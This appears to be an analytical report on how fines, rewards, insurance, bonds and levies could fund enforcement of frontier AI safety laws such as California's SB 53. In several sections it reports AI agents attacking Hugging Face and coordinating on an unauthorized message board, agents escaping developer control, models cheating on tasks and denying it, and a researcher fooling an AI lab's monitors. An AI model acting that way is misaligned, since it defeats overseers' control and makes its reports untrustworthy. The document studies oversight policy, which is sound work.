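Public agencies can obtain evidence that a complainant cannot. In October 2026 the FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about recent security incidents and their safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios, as summarized by Lau and colleagues, observed that the focus on Anthropic seemed to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC may have had more questions for Anthropic. Either way, private parties cannot sue under the law the FTC uses, so nobody else can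 bring the same case against a company the agency does not pursue.

State attorneys general can also act outside the frontier AI statutes. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order could cost a developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty, but whoever first discovered the problem would receive no money from it.

### California's unfair competition law

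In November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

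Private plaintiffs recover little money under this law. A court can order the defendant to stop an unfair practice and to return money it took from the plaintiff, but it cannot award damages. Only public prosecutors can seek the law's civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the non-profits won, they might recover their lawyers' fees under a separate California statute for cases that benefit the public. An organization that relied on such suits would therefore depend on recovered legal fees for income, as many Proposition 65 enforcers largely do, and would earn nothing from cases it lost.

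The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, a requirement that voters added in 2004 after the Trevor Law Group's mass claims against small businesses. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations. It held that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering a policy that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A safety group that had already diverted staff to help people harmed by AI might qualify, but a body set up only to bring suits probably would not.

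The unfair competition law might also let private groups enforce SB 53 indirectly. The law covers any unlawful business practice, so California courts have let plaintiffs use it to challenge violations of statutes that gave them no right to sue. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, but the same section does not mention suits for an injunction. A group with standing could therefore ask a judge to order a developer to follow its own framework. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the state. The group has a reasonable argument, but if it won, it would get an order and perhaps its legal fees, with no share of a fine. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its present form, the group would also lose the state duty its claim depends on.

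### Suits that offer a share of the money

Private plaintiffs can recover much more under federal antitrust law, which allows three times their losses plus legal fees. In September 2026 four people who paid for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under that law, alleging that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models as a safety measure, and OpenAI had agreed to do so.

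The subscribers may lose, because companies can lawfully reach the same decision independently. But if an association of AI developers enforced safety rules by telling its members to delay a dangerous model, customers could bring a similar suit against them for three times any resulting loss. Legislators would probably need to exempt such an association from antitrust law and have the government supervise it to prevent it from also fixing prices.

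The False Claims Act can pay someone who exposes a safety failure, but only if the developer also cheated the federal government. For example, if a federal contract required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities and the developer falsely certified that it had, an employee could sue on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit) and receive part of any money recovered.

Cybersecurity cases have followed this pattern. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. The former employee who sued received $2.61 million. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment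 were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. Neither company admitted liability.

The Illumina case is a useful precedent for AI because a skipped safety test might not cause any visible harm either. But a relator would have to show that the test mattered to the government's decision to pay. If the contract had no terms about testing, or officials knew about the omission and kept paying, the suit would probably fail. The Act also would not cover a model the developer never sold to the government.

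### Rewards paid from fines

A whistleblower reward programme pays an informant part of the fine but leaves the case to a public agency. Congress created the leading American example in 2010 for securities fraud. If a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays that person 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The awards come from a fund that the SEC replenishes with penalties it does not return to injured investors.

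This arrangement avoids the financial problem that Polinsky found with fine-financed enforcers. When enforcement works well, few people break the law, so the programme collects few fines but also owes few awards. The agency's investigators still receive their salaries, and most whistleblowers have other jobs.

The award is always smaller than the fine, so a company could gain by bribing a whistleblower to stay silent, as Garoupa and Klerman described. SEC rules make such a deal risky by forbidding companies to impede reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements.

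Some AI safety violations could already lead to an SEC whistleblower award. In documents filed for a public share offering in October 2026, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose catastrophic risks. If any developer falsely told investors that it had carried out an important safety test, an employee could report the statement to the SEC. An outsider could also qualify for an award if their analysis of public documents revealed something not generally known. The SEC pays only individuals, so a watchdog's researcher could claim an award but the watchdog itself could not.

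The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would copy this model for export controls on advanced AI chips. Whistleblowers would receive between 10% and 30% of fines over $1 million, from a fund financed by the fines. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls particularly needs tips because, as Ball described, it is underfunded.

Chip smuggling suits whistleblower rewards because it requires many people, including brokers, shippers and data-centre staff. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. An employee with shipping records could help prove or disprove such a claim. The possible award is also large, because fines under export law can reach twice the value of the transaction. An illegal sale worth $50 million could lead to a $100 million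 fine and an award of $10 million to $30 million.

The Senate has passed the bill that would create the reward programme, but if the House does not pass it before January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. The programme could also become law through the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers have been trying to add stricter chip controls. Either way, it would pay only for evidence of illegal chip sales, so an employee who reported that a developer had skipped a safety test on lawfully purchased chips would receive nothing.

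The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover that employee but offer no reward. It would forbid employers from punishing people who report AI security weaknesses or violations. An employee fired for reporting could seek reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. California already protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers, but they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees in court, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

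This kind of protection at best leaves an honest employee no worse off. It may not be enough for someone whose career and shares depend on the company, because future employers may avoid hiring a known whistleblower even if the current employer obeys the law. A reward could compensate for that risk.

If California added the securities programme's terms to SB 53, an employee who proved a single serious breach of a safety framework would earn nothing. An award requires penalties of more than $1 million, and the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. To make the reward available, the legislature would have to lower the threshold, raise the penalty or count each day as a separate violation, as the FRONTIER Act does.

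## Whether fines could pay for enforcement against frontier developers

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would limit a private enforcer's income as well as an informant's reward. If California gave a private body a quarter of every penalty, the body could plausibly earn about $1 million a year, roughly an eighth of what one existing AI evaluator spends. Larger fines would raise its average income, but the money would arrive only occasionally and after long court cases. The body would also find it much easier to prove that documents were missing than to prove dangerous breaches inside a company.

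### Breaches that outsiders can see

Missing documents are the easiest breaches to spot. In September 2026 the Midas Project used public documents to allege that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the allegations concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. In that policy, OpenAI promised to give each new model separate risk tiers, from one to three, for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without listing a tier for any of them.

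OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. An outsider can prove that the tiers are missing from OpenAI's public reports, but not that OpenAI never assigned them privately. Proving even a breach this visible could therefore depend on internal documents, or on how a judge interprets what the framework promised.

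Outsiders can also test the models. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. One benchmark measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons defeats a model's safeguards. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Another measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

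These results show how a model behaves but not whether its developer followed the required procedures. The frontier safety laws set no maximum rate for either problem, so Google would owe no fine for its higher figures. If a developer promised in its framework that fewer than 3% of attempts would succeed, a result of 5.7% would be good evidence of a breach. But developers write their own frameworks, and a developer that expected to be fined would have a reason to leave such numbers out.

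Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. An accused developer would want to examine the questions, and a judge would probably have to let the developer's lawyers and experts do so in confidence. If the questions leaked, Gray Swan would have to write new ones.

A strict rule might also put every developer in breach. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. If the law had banned cheating outright, an enforcer could have collected a fine for each model without learning which was most dangerous.

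### Breaches hidden inside a company

A released model may behave well in outside tests even if its developer skipped a required test. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and they usually cannot discover an incident that the company did not disclose.

Sometimes the company does not know either. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it days later. Victims can therefore expose some failures, but only those that affect them.

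The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In November, non-profits sued five developers. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that several companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar incidents involving their models. No court has yet ruled on either set of allegations.

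A private enforcer would usually have less information than the Attorney General did. It could demand documents after suing, but it would first need enough evidence to describe the breach. Many of the 80 incidents may not have been breaches, because SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

Assessors with access to a company's internal systems can establish much more. METR, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published a report in May 2026 on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave it private information about how they used these models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large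 one from an active company investigation.

For the same project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately had they also read the researcher's notes. An outsider could hardly have learned any of this from Anthropic's published documents.

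METR also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorized shared message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Developers granted this access voluntarily. They would have little reason to invite METR back if it collected a fine for every fault it found, so an enforcer financed by fines would need a legal right to inspect. Even assessors who impose no fines may have to accept a developer's conditions. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

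Employees are the other main source of information. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from many industries. At least 90% worked for the organization they exposed. One of the few outsiders was Harry Markopolos, who detected Bernard Madoff's fraud from the investment returns Madoff reported.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the sample suffered retaliation. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years, a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. Because the sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent, it cannot be used to estimate how likely an employee is to report a skipped test. It does suggest that an enforcer without inside informants would miss many hidden violations.

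*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry and recommended protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. These measures would help an enforcer find violations but would not pay its staff.

### A year's income from fixed fines

Suppose that eight developers are subject to the law. This is a reasonable number, since Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, from a non-profit AI evaluator, names seven companies as examples of frontier developers. Each commits one breach every two years that a private body can prove. The court always imposes the full $1 million, and the body receives 25%, the same share as a private enforcer under Proposition 65. Its yearly income is

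8 × 0.5 × $1 million × 0.25 = $1 million

METR spent $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. To cover the same spending, an enforcer would have to win 33 maximum fines a year, more than four from each developer. It might need fewer researchers than METR, but it would have to pay for lawsuits, which METR does not bring.

| Change to the assumptions | Fines in a year | The body's income |
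|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $1 million |
| The body keeps the whole fine | $4 million | $4 million |
| Developers commit half as many breaches | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Courts impose $250,000 on average | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Each breach lasts 30 days and every day counts separately | $120 million | $30 million |
| Days count only after a warning, and developers comply within two | $8 million | $2 million |

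None of these figures includes legal costs. If each case cost $300,000, the four cases in the original example would cost $1.2 million and the body would lose money, unless the developers also had to pay its lawyers.

The original assumptions probably overestimate income from fines, because a developer can avoid most fines for missing paperwork by assigning someone to publish the documents on time. If developers did this in response to fines, the law would be working, but the enforcement body would lose the part of its income that is easiest to collect.

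Counting each day of a breach as a separate violation, as the FRONTIER Act would, could solve the income problem. But the body would then gain $250,000 for every day it waited before reporting a breach. The legislature could remove that incentive by starting the count when the body warns the developer. Most developers would then supply a missing document quickly, and the body's income would again be too low to support a staff like METR's.

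### Fines set as a share of turnover

Suppose an American law copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover and gave a private enforcement body 25% of each fine. If a developer with a turnover of $20 billion broke the law and a court fined it 1% of its turnover, or $200 million, the body would receive $50 million.

Such cases would be rare and difficult. If the body brought one every two years and won 30% of them, its average yearly income would be

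0.5 × 0.3 × $50 million = $7.5 million

This is close to what METR spent in 2025, but the body would win only once every six or seven years on average. In ten years it would bring five cases, and the chance of losing all five would be

0.7^5 ≈ 17%

An enforcement body financed by fines would need $82 million in reserve to operate for ten years without a win. Donors might provide it, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. But the body would then be funded by donations rather than fines for its first ten years.

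The developer would also have four times as much at stake as the body. If better lawyers and experts reduced the body's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, the developer would save $20 million on average, so it could sensibly spend up to that amount on them. The body would lose only $5 million on average. A body with an $8 million budget could not match the developer's spending.

California's case against OpenAI suggests what such an enforcer would face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the Attorney General wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. A share of those profits could be worth far more than an SB 53 penalty. But OpenAI disputes the case, and the Attorney General says he struggled to get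 evidence even with subpoenas. Taxpayers pay his staff while he waits for a judgment, but an enforcer financed by fines could not count on that support.

### Harms too large for a fine

Suppose a skipped test creates a one-in-10,000 chance that a model helps someone kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the harm would be $1 trillion. Few companies could pay a fine that large, and a developer that caused such a disaster would probably lose much of its value before a court could fine it.

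An enforcer should therefore act when the developer skips the test. The expected harm at that point is $100 million, but under SB 53's limit the enforcer could earn at most $250,000, the same amount it would receive for proving that a developer had published a document late. If it needed to cover its costs, it would spend no more than that looking for a skipped test. It would earn nothing if it persuaded the developer to run the test before releasing the model.

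Robin Hanson has proposed charging developers for less serious accidents that could have become catastrophes. His concern in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* is "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast and escapes human control. He expects many near misses for every disaster of this kind, so heavy damages for near misses should also make developers more careful about the worst case. A developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. It would owe

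*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to victims, *M* is a fixed amount above zero, *F* is a multiplier greater than one, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI system that acts as an agent, handles a wide range of tasks, deceives people intentionally, resists its owners or steals other people's property. Negligent monitoring by the owner is another.

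Suppose an incident like the Hugging Face attack did $2 million of harm, and the law set *M* at $8 million and *F* at 2. If the agents acted autonomously, could handle a wide range of tasks and used stolen credentials, three signs would apply and the developer would owe $80 million. If a court also found that the developer had monitored the agents negligently, it would owe $160 million.

This formula rewards good monitoring only among developers that get caught. A developer that hid the incident would pay nothing, and larger damages would give it more reason to hide it. Near-miss damages would therefore need strict reporting rules and rewards for employees who exposed a concealed incident.

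### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance, as in Hanson's bounty scheme, would provide some money when a developer could not pay and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, but Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

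An insurer could not pay $1 trillion even if it estimated the risk perfectly. Suppose the law required $5 billion of cover. The insurer's expected payment for the one-in-10,000 disaster would be only $500,000, or 0.5% of the expected harm. If the missing test cost $3 million, the developer would not run it just to save $500,000 in premiums.

Near-miss damages could make the premium more useful. If skipping the test also created a one-in-twenty chance of an incident that cost $80 million, the insurer would expect to pay another $4 million. The developer would then save money by running the test. An insurer could cover such incidents fairly easily and, if developers reported them, learn over time how often they happen.

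Extinction Bounties is undecided on compulsory insurance because it finds no "knockdown arguments" on either side. It proposes jail for offenders who cannot pay even after selling what they own, and skilled workers might earn money towards their fines there. The threat of jail could deter individual researchers, but a company cannot go to jail, and it might be hard to prove which of its managers had known about a skipped test.

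A government could also require a bond, which is money that the developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. American coal-mining companies already post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. An AI developer could post a bond before training a frontier model and recover it in stages as inspectors confirmed that it had run the required tests. The developer would then gain from proving that it had complied, and an enforcer would not have to collect the money from it after a violation.

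Bonds could also provide a steady income. If eight developers each deposited $100 million at 4% interest, the deposits would earn $32 million a year, almost four times METR's spending in 2025. A body paid from the interest would not depend on violations for its income. This would in effect be a levy on developers, since they would give up the interest.

Officials can estimate the cost of restoring a mine, but no company could deposit a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe, and insurance policies have the same limit. A bond large enough to matter to Google might prevent a start-up from competing, so the amount would have to depend on the company's size as well as the danger its models posed.

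### Settlements, staff and rivals' money

A body that depends on a few large cases would be under pressure to settle them cheaply. In the turnover example, the developer has a 30% chance of paying $200 million, so its expected fine is $60 million. If the developer offered to settle for $40 million, the body's share would be $10 million, compared with an average of $15 million from a trial that it would probably lose. A body with only a few months' wages left would be likely to accept, and the public would receive less than the expected fine.

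If fines were smaller, the same few companies would pay the enforcement body year after year. Without bribing anyone, a developer could regularly offer it easy settlements over late documents, which would cover its staff's wages and keep its investigators too busy to pursue a harder case.

Developers could also influence the body through its staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR has to compete with frontier developers to hire the people it needs. An enforcer would need similar people. Some would hope to join a developer later, and an investigator who had won a large fine against one might worry about finding a job there. A legislature could ban investigators from joining a developer for two years after leaving the body, but the field has so few potential employers that the ban would make investigators harder to recruit.

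Donations create a different risk. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted personal donations. It took no money from the companies. It gives funders no editorial control, discloses relevant donations when it publishes an evaluation, and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

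These are sensible precautions, and the donations are not evidence of bias. But if an enforcer with similar funding sued Google, Google could point out that its rivals' employees helped pay for the case. The enforcer might also hesitate to sue Anthropic if losing those donors would cost it a third of its income.

METR has refused payment from frontier developers for its evaluations and describes itself as funded by donations. But developers provide the access and computing credits it uses to test their models, so they could still make its work difficult. Other evaluators depend heavily on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is more than 22 years of income in the example with fixed fines.

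Fines would free an enforcer from these donors, but a large developer could still influence the rules being enforced. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but might also create an obstacle for OpenAI's competitors. If a new rule were cheap for OpenAI and expensive for smaller developers, a body funded by fines would probably collect more from the smaller ones.

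### Five designs compared

A levy would give an enforcer a stable income at little cost to the industry. About $1 million a year from each of the eight developers would match METR's 2025 spending, and that is roughly 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover. The body could still seek fines, but it would not need them to pay its staff. The government would have to fix the levy several years in advance, as it would with a grant.

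Large, rare fines suit a reward fund for insiders better than a permanent body, because an employee with another income can wait years for an award. Beri and Baker suggest paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty. That would be $20 million to $60 million on a $200 million fine, but only $100,000 to $300,000 on a $1 million fine, which may be too little for someone who risks a career at a frontier developer. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in their sample appeared to act partly for moral reasons, so money is not the only motive. Beri and Baker also recommend protection against retaliation, anonymous reporting and enough staff to process the tips.

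A self-regulatory organization could require its members to open their records, but it would depend on dues from the few large members it was meant to police. Accredited auditors could inspect every developer if the law made audits compulsory, and the Gujarat trial supports assigning and paying them centrally.

In the table, "legal footing" refers to American law.

| Design | Detection | Stable income | Independence | Legal footing |
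|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | Good for missing documents, poor for skipped tests and secret incidents | Poor, because small fines raise too little and large ones are rare | Free of donors, but under pressure to settle | Possible through qui tam suits, although courts have not settled every objection; weak if the body also judges cases |
| Fines plus a levy | Better, because the body can afford long investigations, but it still needs a right to inspect | Good if the government fixes the levy in advance and ignores income from fines | Good if developers cannot withhold the levy or choose the body's leaders | Needs a new law, with a public agency approving charges, penalties and settlements |
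| Reward fund for insiders | Best for hidden breaches, but only if an employee comes forward | Good if a public budget pays the staff and fines pay the awards | Good towards developers, but officials can ignore a tip | Strong, with the securities programme as a model, but AI safety would need its own law |
| Self-regulatory organization | Potentially good, because members must open their records | Good while members stay | Weak when a few large members dominate | Voluntary membership rests on contract, which limits fines; compulsory membership needs close supervision by an agency |
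| Accredited auditors | Good for skipped tests and internal models if auditors have full access | Good if every developer must pay for audits | Weak if developers choose their auditors, better with random assignment and central payment | Strong if auditors only report and officials impose penalties; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
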